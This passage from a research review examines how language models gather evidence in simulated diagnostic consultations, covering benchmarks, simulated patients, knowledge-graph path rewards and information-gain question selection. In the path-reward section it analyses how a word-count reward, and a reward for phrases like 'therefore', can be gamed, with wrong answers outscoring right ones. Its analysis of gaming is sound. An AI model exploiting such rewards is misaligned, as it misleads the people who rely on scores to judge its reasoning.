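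Tracking each diagnosis through the rounds gives a second argument for anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first impression. Of 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the last. But 156 of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct (51%) also lost full marks, mostly because the last round required a more specific answer. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but left out part of its formal classification. Many of the 212 may therefore reflect the harder final question rather than anchoring. The models also differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

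The abstract states that reasoning quality "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56. The data still show that reasoning can look good when the answer is poor. On a rubric designed for doctors' notes, 91% of the reasoning met the threshold for high quality, although the models' average accuracy was far lower.

OncoRounds is a small test of one specialty, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the tested models, graded the answers by majority vote. Their grades agreed well with those of a haematologist (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), who had also written the cases.

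### Separating the questions from the diagnosis

A model can fail an interactive test because it asks poor questions or because it misreads the answers. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, separated these causes using 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model started with a one-sentence referral and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order examinations and tests. A program looked up the real results in the published case.

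Ravenda and colleagues also gave each model the full case. In a third run, they gave each model the questions, answers and test results that GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner, had collected, and asked only for a diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were correct or partly correct.

| Model | Full case | Own questions | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
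| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower when it had to ask its own questions than when it had the full case. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with the full case but third with its own questions. With GLM's questions, it did about as well as GLM. The three weakest models roughly doubled their scores with GLM's questions and recovered about two-thirds of the points they had lost. This is the best evidence so far that asking and diagnosing are separate skills, because the models and cases stayed the same and only the questioner changed.

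GPT-6 Luna, however, regained only 9 of the 37 points it had lost. GLM may have missed important findings too, but the full case can also include a biopsy that nearly identifies the disease, which the real doctors ordered because they already suspected it. Some of the models may also have seen these published cases in training, and a model would probably recognise a whole case more easily than a few scattered findings. Either effect would make the gap overstate the models' weakness in asking questions.

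Partly correct answers count as successes in the table. If only fully correct answers count, GLM scored 36.6% with its own questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of the seven models evaluated, also played the patient, supplied the test results and graded the answers. Ravenda and colleagues say that larger reasoning models and medical models still need testing.

Conversation length didn't explain the results. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all 50 turns, but their scores were more than 20 points apart. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one. In OncoRounds the models seemed to stop too early, but here the bigger problem was probably which questions they chose.

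Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, examined that choice step by step in 181 cases that the model could diagnose when it saw all the findings. In one run, the model requested findings one at a time. In the other, it read all the findings without the diagnosis and selected the most useful, and a fresh copy then diagnosed the patient from those alone. After three requests, 33.1% of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 73.5% after three selected findings. After twelve, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%.

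A quarter of the model's requests were for information it already had, and 16% matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced only about two new findings. But when Ling limited the hand-picked findings to the same number, they still led to the correct diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. Showing the model a list of the available findings, with the results hidden, didn't help. Adding the most useful missed finding to a case the model had got wrong corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another finding from the same case. This suggests that missing evidence at least partly caused the errors.

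A model that picks findings after seeing the results has an advantage that no doctor has. In the three-disease example, a "yes" to question C is very valuable for a patient who has D3, but the doctor can't know beforehand that the answer will be "yes". Part of Ling's gap is therefore the ordinary uncertainty of medicine, and he presents the hindsight score as an upper reference, not as a target that a model could reach. (The paper is also inconsistent about which model it studied. The main text names GPT-5.5, and the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2.)

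*DiagTrace* (2026) gives models the correct diagnosis at the start and requires them to request the evidence for it. The models still differed widely in how much evidence they found.

### Knowing what is missing and when to stop

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can tell how much they don't know. They built problems in which a known number of missing facts, $k$, is needed to reach a single answer. In one of their examples, a hidden animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three more facts, whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, are enough to identify any of the four, though gills alone would identify a shark.

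The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Giving them the true number helped only slightly, and they often answered before they had enough information. They could solve the logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty was in finding those facts. The problems need no medicine, which suggests that the weakness isn't a gap in medical knowledge.

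Huang and colleagues also made problems from the decision trees in clinical guidelines, where an earlier finding determines which later ones matter. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

A model in a clinic can ask a question, give a diagnosis, or hand the patient over to a doctor. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models these options on 50 synthetic cases, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same action. With all the evidence showing, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of the cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B still chose to ask in half of them. The models were not told how much evidence remained, so Qwen's choice to ask wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it would have delayed many consultations with no benefit.

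Yang and Wu then compared the question that Qwen chose with a random question about the same patient. In 105 such pairs, Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after the random one. It gave a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after its own question and 38.1% after the random one. Neither difference was clearly larger than chance would produce. When Qwen gave a diagnosis, it was right about equally often in both conditions (64.8% and 66.7%), so its own questions may have made it more willing to diagnose without making its diagnoses more reliable. The test is small, and the random question was the same as Qwen's in 24 of the pairs, which would hide some of the benefit of a good choice. Larger benchmarks could easily add a random question as a control.

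### How far to trust a simulated patient

All of these tests replace the patient with a program or a written record. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 conversations based on real general-practice records and judged that 93.8% of the simulated patient's turns could have come from a real patient. However, *DIPSY* (2026), a paper on psychiatric interviews, points out that simulated patients may reveal more than the doctor asked for. A model could then collect findings without asking good questions. EviMed and Hx2Dx try to prevent this by limiting what the patient can say in each answer.

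A better check is to compare simulated patients with people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) does this over 60 interview scenarios, using both simulated patients and clinicians playing patients. A model trained to interview did better than its untrained version with both kinds of patient. The improvement looked larger with simulated patients, and the simulation hardly predicted which scenarios would improve most with clinicians. Simulated patients may therefore be good enough to show which of two models is better overall, but not by how much.

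The written cases are probably a larger problem. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients, all emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diseases. The models were right 25.4% of the time with information recorded when the patient arrived, 39.7% with the kind of summary benchmark builders write, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge report.

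People write discharge reports after they know the diagnosis, so they select the symptoms that fit it. Removing disease names from the text didn't shrink the gap. Zhu and colleagues call their figures an upper bound because MIMIC-IV lacks the history the doctor took at the bedside, which would have included some of the extra details. Giving the diagnosis to the program that simulates test results made almost no difference to those results, although benchmark builders try hard to avoid revealing it.

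If this holds for other benchmarks, interactive scores are too high, because the patient's story was tidied by someone who knew the answer. The ranking of models may be more reliable, since six interactive models in the study scored higher with the tidier summaries but their order barely changed. However, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work, *PULSE-CARE*, in which models' scores changed substantially when researchers replaced one simulated patient with another.

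### Comparisons with doctors

A loss of 30 points doesn't by itself show that a model asks poor questions, because a doctor would also do worse with a one-sentence referral than with a complete case. Few studies have tested doctors and models on the same consultations, and their results conflict.

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, used 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Eight physicians, three still in training, each questioned simulated patients in some of the cases. The physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 57.0% of cases. Four general models scored higher: Kimi K3 (78.7%), Claude Opus 5 (74.0%), GPT-5.6-sol (70.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (66.7%). Doctorina, a medical product built around language models, scored 82.0%.

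Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, but this matters less for the results of the general models, which were Doctorina's competitors. The set-up is a bigger problem because the cases were invented, reviewers assessed the general models separately from the physicians, and the simulated consultations removed much of what doctors normally rely on, such as seeing and touching the patient. The study also had no run with the full case, so it is unclear whether the models asked better questions than the physicians or asked worse ones and made up for it with a wider knowledge of diseases, as GPT-5 seems to have done in EviMed.

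Nkansah and colleagues summarise two earlier comparisons of models with physicians, which had opposite results. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, made more accurate diagnoses than primary-care physicians in a text-based randomised trial with actors as patients. On cases drawn from real patients' records, general language models did worse than physicians, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step. The models in both comparisons are older than those in the Polish study, so the second result may no longer hold.

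Researchers could test whether models ask worse questions than doctors by repeating the experiment with GLM's transcripts and including doctors. Doctors and models would each diagnose from the other's questions as well as their own. None of these studies did this, so the evidence that models ask poorly comes mainly from comparing them with one another and with their own performance on full cases.

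## Can a knowledge graph guide reasoning and the choice of questions?

Most work so far has used the graph as a store of facts that a model learns or looks up, but some researchers also use the links between facts. Some turn chains of linked facts into practice questions and reward a model for reasoning along the chain. Others search the graph during a consultation for the symptom that would best separate the diseases still being considered. Training on the practice questions has raised scores on tests made from the same graph, but the model doesn't ask any questions itself. Searching the graph during a consultation has given the best evidence so far that a graph can improve diagnostic inquiry, although the tests are small.

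### From paths to practice questions

A path is a chain of triples in which the tail of one is the head of the next:

- (diabetes mellitus, predisposes to, kidney diseases)
- (kidney diseases, causes, anaemia)

Each triple is one hop. This two-hop path explains how diabetes can lead to anaemia, which neither triple records alone. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, argue that models should learn a field this way, starting from simple facts and combining them. They used QA-GNN's small graph of drugs and diseases, which has 44,561 relationships. They left out relations such as "is a subtype of", so that the questions would not test classification. Their program then makes each question as follows:

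1. It picks a starting concept, favouring those it has used least.
2. It moves at random from concept to concept, one to three times, without going back.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the path and writes a short patient case with four options, linking the first concept to the last.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reads the path and writes out the reasoning.
5. Two models check that the answer follows from the case and the path. The program keeps the question only if both approve.

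One path runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a disease in which tiny stones fill the air sacs of the lungs, through high pressure in the lung arteries to nitric oxide, which treats the high pressure. The question describes a breathless man with sand-like shadows on his scan and asks for the best treatment. The correct option is sildenafil, which also treats the high pressure, and nitric oxide is not among the options. So the question is related to the path, but its answer isn't on it.

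Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open model already trained to reason step by step, on 24,000 of these questions to produce QwQ-Med-3. They limited the training paths to three hops because longer ones often passed through weak or meaningless links. They tested the model on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions made by the same process and spread evenly over 15 disease categories. It has 1,500 two-hop questions, 1,500 three-hop, 450 four-hop and 225 five-hop.

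QwQ-Med-3 scored higher on ICD-Bench than the original QwQ-32B and two leading commercial models of the time, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial models gave one answer per question, while QwQ-Med-3 could answer up to 16 times and take a majority vote, so part of its lead over them comes from the extra attempts.

On questions written by other people, the extra training made much less difference. With one answer per question, accuracy on MedQA fell from 85.6% to 82.7%, but it rose from 71.0% to 76.0% on PubMedQA and from 69.3% to 71.0% on MedMCQA. With majority voting for both models, the gain on PubMedQA almost disappeared (78.0% against 78.2%), and MedQA was still 1.7 points lower. Dedhia and colleagues suggest that these tests mostly measure recall. That may be true, but a model that had become much better at medical reasoning should not get worse at MedQA.

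### Rewarding a model for naming the path

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added reinforcement learning. They made 24,660 questions by the same process, fine-tuned a model on 19,660 of them, and used the other 5,000 for practice. The model makes two attempts at each practice question, and the reward for an attempt is

$$R=R_{bin}+R_{path}$$

$R_{bin}$ is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second part measures how much of the path appears in the model's reasoning:

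$$R_{path}=\phi\cdot\min\Big(1.2\,\frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}+0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\,|T(r)\cap T(P)|\ge 2\,\big],\ 1.5\Big)$$

$T(r)$ is the set of words in the reasoning, and $T(P)$ is the set of words in the names of the path's concepts. The fraction is the share of the path's words that the model used. The second term adds 0.3 if the model used at least two of them, and $\phi$ lowers the reward for repetitive text.

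Suppose the path from diabetes to anaemia gives five words: diabetes, mellitus, kidney, diseases and anaemia. A model that answers correctly and uses only "kidney" and "anaemia" gets 0.1 + 1.2 × 2/5 + 0.3 = 0.88. A model that answers correctly without using any of the words gets 0.1, and a model that uses all five but answers wrongly gets −1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A wrong answer therefore earns more than a right one whenever the wrong one uses more than two-thirds of the path's words and the right one uses none.

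The formula also ignores the relations and the order of the concepts. Reasoning that has anaemia causing kidney disease and kidney disease causing diabetes would score as high as the correct chain. The paper's outline of the algorithm describes checking whole triples, but the formula counts words. Counting words is attractive mainly because it takes little compute and needs no human judges. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues tried the stricter method of training a language model to judge whether a path through the UMLS leads to the right diagnosis. According to Kansal and Jha, that approach was brittle and transferred poorly to diagnostic tasks.

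### How much the path reward adds

Kansal and Jha first compared different rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives accuracy on ICD-Bench in per cent.

| Training | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (all questions) | Right or wrong answer | 70.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (all questions) | Right or wrong answer, plus path | 68.4 |
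| Fine-tuning alone | – | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Path only | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Answer, with the heavy penalty for errors | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Answer with the heavy penalty, plus path | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Answer without the heavy penalty, plus path | 68.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone never scored as high as fine-tuning alone, whichever reward Kansal and Jha used and however many questions the model practised on. Using all 24,660 questions instead of 5,000 raised the best score by less than a point, and training took 65 hours instead of 12. Kansal and Jha conclude that a model has to learn the facts before it can learn to combine them. But the fine-tuning also gave the model thousands of examples of Gemini's reasoning to copy, so some of its benefit may have come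 from the style of reasoning rather than the facts.

After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning without a path reward raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.5%, and the path reward added another 2.7 points. About three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore came from rewarding right answers, which doesn't require a graph once the questions exist. The 2.7 points amount to about 98 questions, more than chance would usually produce in a test of this size. But Kansal and Jha report only one score for each reward, and small changes to the reward had very large effects. Adding the path reward to an ordinary right-or-wrong reward lowered accuracy by 11 points, and combining all the rewards they had tried lowered it to 55.2%. One of those rewards gave credit for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore", which a model can easily produce without reasoning any better.

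In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% of questions correctly after fine-tuning alone and 83.6% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Although the model had trained on paths of at most three hops, adding reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and by 11.1 points on the 225 five-hop questions, which is 25 more correct answers. The model trained with both methods answered 89.3% of the five-hop questions correctly, its best result for any length, and did better on the longest paths than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

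### Does the model follow the path?

Kansal and Jha interpret the rising gain as a sign that the model learned a general way to combine facts. They have some evidence that it wasn't simply memorising. Only 1% of the test questions shared a full chain of three triples with a training question, and the model did no better on those (78.4%) than on questions that shared no triples (82.0%).

But the same language model still wrote both the training and test questions, from the same small graph and with the same instructions. A model trained on thousands of such questions could learn what the question writer tends to treat as the best answer, which would help only on ICD-Bench. QwQ-Med-3's lower score on MedQA fits that explanation. Kansal and Jha tested their own model only on ICD-Bench, so their results don't show how well the skill carries over to other tests. Shuffling the wrong options lowered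 accuracy by only about a point, but the right answer apparently kept its place, so the test would not detect a model that had learned which letter is usually correct.

The number of hops is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. The model did best on five-hop questions, which should have been harder than two-hop questions if each hop added a step. One of the printed examples suggests why. Its path goes from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, through brain tumours and the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide to pregnancy and oxandrolone, a steroid that builds muscle. The question concerns a 17-year-old girl who is having chemotherapy and losing weight, and asks what to consider before giving her something to build muscle. The model correctly chose the risk that steroids pose to an unborn child, but its reasoning skipped the middle of the path, mentioning neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide. The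 model also wrongly described the girl as not yet of childbearing age, and the example still counts as a success.

The answer key may also contain errors, since language models wrote and checked it. In another example, a man with a hormone-producing tumour has low antibody levels, and the option marked correct attributes them to protein loss from diarrhoea and an overactive complement system (a group of immune proteins). But his complement levels are normal, so the case doesn't support the second explanation.

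Doubtful answers could especially affect the results on the hardest questions. Dedhia and colleagues graded difficulty by how often the original QwQ-32B answered correctly, so the hardest group contains the questions it nearly always got wrong. On that group, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.9%, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 48.9% and reinforcement learning to 56.8%. Some of these questions must be truly difficult, but on others a sensible model's answer may differ from the key, and training would then teach the model to give the key's answer.

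Dedhia and colleagues also used a language model to check how many of a path's links appeared in each piece of reasoning. On the shorter questions, the original model's reasoning often included the right links, but its answer was still wrong. This is reasonable evidence that a model can have the facts it needs but fail to combine them. Path training might help a model combine facts, but it can't teach it what to ask, because every question in ICD-Bench states the full case and the reward depends only on the model's response to it.

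### MedKGI: the graph as a map of questions

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGI*, use the graph while the consultation is going on. A program plays the doctor, starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can take up to 20 turns. In each turn it goes through these steps:

1. The language model proposes a differential diagnosis, ideally of about five diseases.
2. The program finds each disease in PrimeKG, first by exact name, then by similar spelling, then by the similarity of the names' vectors.
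3. It collects all the symptoms that PrimeKG links to those diseases.
4. It estimates how likely each disease is, given what the patient has reported and denied.
5. It calculates the information gain of each symptom and passes the best ones to the language model, which words the question.
6. It adds the answer to a running record, laid out like the forms used in medical students' practical examinations.

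The consultation ends at the turn limit or when the differential stops changing. Before stopping early, the program looks for a symptom that could disprove its leading diagnosis and asks about any it finds. This is a sensible guard against premature closure.

In the chest-pain case, the language model might propose a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a torn aorta, pneumonia and acid reflux. The graph would supply the symptoms of all five, and the program would look for the symptom that best separates them. The graph can't add diseases to the list, so if the language model doesn't propose the right one, the program never looks up its symptoms. MYCIN depended on its user in much the same way.

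### What the MedKGI tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the loop with Qwen3-8B on MedQA cases, while other language models played the patient and reported test results. They then removed or replaced one part at a time. Every percentage they report for this set matches a whole number of cases out of 106, so the table also gives the implied number of correct diagnoses.

| Version | Correct | Accuracy (%) | Average turns |
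|---|---|---|---|
| MedKGI in full | 74 | 69.8 | 9.1 |
| Plain dialogue with the same model | 63 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| MedKGI without the running record | 61 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
| MedKGI asking about the symptom with most links | 50 | 47.2 | 17.5 |
| MedKGI without the graph | 47 | 44.3 | 13.4 |
| MedKGI asking about random symptoms | 33 | 31.1 | 19.3 |

The comparison between the full system and the version with random symptoms is the clearest test of how much the choice of question matters, because both use the same graph, facts and language model and differ only in the rule for choosing the question. Accuracy with the random rule was less than half as high, and random questions used up nearly all 20 turns. A plain dialogue with no graph was right almost twice as often as the random version, so the graph lowered accuracy here when the system had no good way of choosing from it.

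The graph's value is better measured by the gain over a plain dialogue with the same model, which was 10.4 points, or 11 of 106 cases. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 25-point drop when they removed the graph, but this overstates its value. The version without the graph scored 15 points below the plain dialogue, so removing it seems to have broken a system built around it. The gains with Qwen models on two other sets were similar, at 9.9 points on cases from a Chinese medical benchmark and 14.5 on picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 11-case gain could be partly luck, but three gains of this size are harder to attribute to chance.

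The results with Llama 3.1 8B were much weaker. On the MedQA cases, MedKGI scored 53.8% and plain dialogue 50.0%, a difference of four cases. On the Chinese set, the scores were 60.3% and 59.6%, a difference of one case out of about 150. Two competing methods without information gain did slightly better than MedKGI on that set. Perhaps Llama proposed worse lists of diseases, and even the best question about the wrong diseases would help little. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

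A language model also wrote the patients' stories from exam questions and their diagnoses, which probably makes the stories tidier than those of real patients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients are cooperative and coherent, while real patients forget things or leave out what embarrasses them.

### An equal share for every symptom

PrimeKG's links don't record how often each disease causes each symptom, so Wang and colleagues use

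$$P(s\mid D)=\frac{1}{|N(D)|}$$

where $N(D)$ is the set of symptoms listed for disease $D$. If a disease has ten listed symptoms, each gets a probability of 10%, and if it has one, that symptom gets 100%. The number therefore depends on how many symptoms the curators listed, and has nothing to do with how many patients have them.

The earlier example of three diseases and three questions shows the effect. Its graph linked symptoms A and B to both D1 and D2, and symptom C to D3 alone. MedKGI's rule gives A and B each a probability of 50% in D1 and in D2, and C a probability of 100% in D3. The table compares the information gain in bits under this rule with the true figure. It assumes that a symptom not listed for a disease never occurs in it and that the program starts with the right base rates of 60%, 30% and 10%. The last column uses the midpoints of the HPO's frequency categories, about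 90% for "very frequent" and 17% for "occasional".

| Question | True frequencies | Equal shares | HPO categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

With equal shares, the program asks about C first and ranks A and B equally, although B is the best question by a wide margin. With even rough categories, B ranks first again. But the program also needs base rates, because if it treats the three diseases as equally common, each question yields about 0.4 bits of information.

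MedKGI does not use base rates either. Its starting probability for a disease is the average similarity between the vector for the disease's name and the vectors for the symptoms the patient has confirmed. This similarity measures how closely the terms are associated in medical text, so a rare disease can score as highly as a common one.

Equal shares also mean that denying a symptom barely lowers the weight of a diagnosis. If the graph lists 20 symptoms for a torn aorta, each gets 5%. When the man with chest pain says that his pain did not tear through to his back, the program multiplies the weight of that diagnosis by 0.95.

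The graph's coverage is also limited. Wang and colleagues count 11,072 links between diseases and symptoms in PrimeKG for 17,080 diseases, so at least 6,000 diseases have no listed symptom to ask about. They acknowledge that the uniform probabilities, and the assumption that symptoms are independent within a disease, may lead to poor questions. The loop worked better than these limits would suggest, possibly because the language model still chooses the candidate diseases, words the questions and makes the final diagnosis, so it can make up for some of the graph's errors.

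### MedClarify: information gain without a graph of symptoms

MedKGI adds both a graph and a calculation of information gain to plain dialogue. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) uses the calculation without a graph and takes the numbers for it from the language model. The model lists possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, then writes candidate questions. It writes some to refute the leading diagnosis, some to support less likely ones, and one to explore something new. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain and updates the scores with Bayes' rule.

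The program does use one piece of structured knowledge, the ICD. It maps each diagnosis to an ICD code and treats diagnoses that are close together in the classification as partly the same. Uncertainty between two types of pneumonia then counts for less than uncertainty between pneumonia and a heart attack. This favours questions that can rule out a whole group of diseases, which was also the idea behind NEOMYCIN's question about weakened defences. The method needs only a hierarchy of diseases, not a graph of symptoms.

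Wong and colleagues tested this on 469 cases with Llama 3.3 70B. They hid the symptoms, history, examination and test results, and let the program recover them from a simulated patient who gave one piece of information per question. MedClarify's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than when the model diagnosed from the opening information alone. The model gained 21.2 points when it asked questions without using information gain to choose them, so choosing by information gain added 5.7 points. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions (9.0 on average, against 9.8).

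On cases from MediQ, the gain was 2.3 points with GPT-5.1, or three cases out of 129, and 7.8 points with DeepSeek-R1. The stronger model may have less to gain because it already asks better questions, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

One of the paper's examples resembles the consultation described earlier. A 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. Without MedClarify, the model asked about breathlessness, pulses, palpitations and arm pain, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Wong and colleagues chose this example, so it may not be typical, and their simulated patients answer clearly, which real patients often don't.

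MedClarify's confidence scores also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the model asking freely. This matters because a program that stops asking questions at a fixed level of confidence will stop too early if its confidence is inflated.

The two studies don't show whether a graph adds anything to choosing questions by information gain. MedKGI's improvement over plain dialogue was larger (10.4 points on MedQA cases, against 4.1 for MedClarify), but it started from a much smaller model, and the cases and simulated patients were different. Testing the graph's contribution would require running the same loop on the same cases, once with probabilities from a graph and once with the model's own. Neither system accounts for the harm of a missed disease or the price of a test when choosing a question, so neither would ask early about a torn aorta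 unless that question happened to have high information gain.

### Graphs with graded links

A graph can have better numbers, as INTERNIST-1's did in the 1970s. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) reviews later examples, including a clinical graph whose links carry likelihood ratios (how much a finding raises or lowers the odds of a disease) and large probabilistic networks derived from Orphanet and the HPO.

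His own system, CKG Reasoner, puts four grades on each link between a disease and a finding:

- how specific the finding is to the disease
- how important it is in practice
- how strongly its presence supports the disease
- how strongly its absence counts against the disease

Support and contradiction need separate numbers because a finding can be much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. An uncommon but characteristic sign might get 0.8 for support and only 0.2 for contradiction. A symptom that nearly every patient has, but that many other diseases also cause, might get 0.6 for support and 0.7 for contradiction. MedKGI's single number per disease can't express this difference, but INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths and frequencies could.

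When a finding fits the disease, the program multiplies the first three grades and adds the result to the disease's score. A perfect match on a "hallmark" finding (0.85) of critical importance (1) with strong support (0.8) adds about 0.67. A complete mismatch subtracts about as much as the contradiction grade. Missing findings don't change the score, so a test that nobody ordered doesn't count as a negative result.

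Das based the links on guidance from the WHO and other health agencies, and set the scales himself rather than fitting them to patients' outcomes. He points out that the resulting scores are not calibrated probabilities. They can be negative or greater than one, so a program could not put them straight into the formula for information gain.

He tested the system on six existing sets of patient records, four for dengue and one each for malaria and influenza. On a scale from 0 to 1, the F1 scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.996 for dengue, and were 0.70 for malaria and 0.84 for influenza. The spread among the dengue sets suggests that performance depends heavily on which findings a hospital recorded. In each test, the system only had to decide whether patients had one particular disease, not choose among competing diagnoses. The influenza records also included the result of a laboratory test for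 the virus, which is nearly enough to make the diagnosis on its own.

CKG Reasoner doesn't ask questions, and Das lists that as future work. But it does list the important findings still missing for each disease, which a questioning program could use. If this list used measured frequencies instead of hand-set grades, it could replace the equal shares in a loop like MedKGI's. Testing whether the graph's medical content was responsible for any gain would then require comparisons with a version that uses the model's own probabilities, as in MedClarify, and a version with the graph's links shuffled.

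## Can a model learn inquiry by practice, or be given a procedure for it?

A loop like MedKGI's gives a language model better questions to choose from. Developers have also worked on the model's questioning policy, either by letting it practise on simulated patients and rewarding the consultations that go well, or by writing a procedure for it to follow. Both approaches have raised scores in simulated consultations. But practice can also teach a model to stop asking questions too soon, and with a strong model the best-known procedure has done more to reduce spending on tests than to improve the diagnosis.

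### Practising on invented results: DiagGym and DiagAgent

A model can't learn by trial and error on real patients, and hospital records are limited as a substitute because they hold only the results of tests that doctors ordered. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DiagGym, a language model trained on hospital records by ordinary next-token prediction. DiagGym reads the patient's background, the true diagnosis, the results so far and the requested examination, then writes a made-up but plausible result as text.

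The test of DiagGym covered 863 patients, each with a different disease. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of DiagGym's complete sets of results free of contradictions, compared with 88.8% of DeepSeek-v3's. DiagGym's numerical results were also much closer to the real distribution than DeepSeek-v3's, though they varied slightly less than real patients' results.

The model that practises in DiagGym is DiagAgent. It starts with the patient's complaint and history but not the diagnosis, and at each turn it either orders an examination or commits to a diagnosis. Its reward is

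$$\mathcal{R}=\lambda_1 r_{diag}+\lambda_2 r_{exam}+\lambda_3 r_{turn}$$

where $r_{diag}$ rewards a correct diagnosis, $r_{exam}$ rewards relevant examinations, and $r_{turn}$ rewards using fewer turns. The three weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

Qiu and colleagues compared DiagAgent with 11 language models and two agents that rely only on prompts. On full consultations with patients from MIMIC-IV, it beat the nearest competitor by 11.2% in diagnostic accuracy and 17.6% in choosing examinations. On cases from three other sources, its lead in accuracy was much smaller (63.8% against 60.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet). Its lead was wider on physician-written checklists that score the steps of the work-up (50.3 against 39.1).

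The full consultations also took place in DiagGym, so DiagAgent was tested in the simulator it had trained in and may have learned that simulator's habits. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with real observations, in which the model makes only one decision. On the three outside sources, DiagAgent chose a suitable next examination 65.3% of the time and GPT-4o 52.1%, so some of its skill carries over to real observations.

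DiagAgent practises ordering tests but not asking questions, because it receives the patient's history at the start. For MIMIC-IV patients, that history comes from reports written after the diagnosis, and Zhu and colleagues found that using such reports makes a case considerably easier to diagnose.

### Copying good consultations: MedAction

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, looked at what goes wrong before designing the practice. They examined 222 cases worked by MedGemma, a medical model, of which it got 155 wrong, and found three recurring failures:

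- It ordered tests that had no clear connection to the diseases it said it was considering.
- It misjudged new results, and either clung to its first diagnosis or jumped between unrelated ones.
- It lost track of which tests it had ordered and what they had found.

Hsu and colleagues blame the training data, which prepares models to reason from complete information but not to act on partial information. To supply better data, they turned 2,896 published case reports into interactive cases. Each has an opening description and a list of the tests in the report, and a request for any other test returns "unavailable".

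Two stronger models, Baichuan-M3 and GPT-5.4 mini, then worked through the cases many times. At every turn they had to write a ranked differential, name the main remaining uncertainty, and choose tests to resolve it. Some attempts started partway through earlier ones, to produce different continuations from the same evidence.

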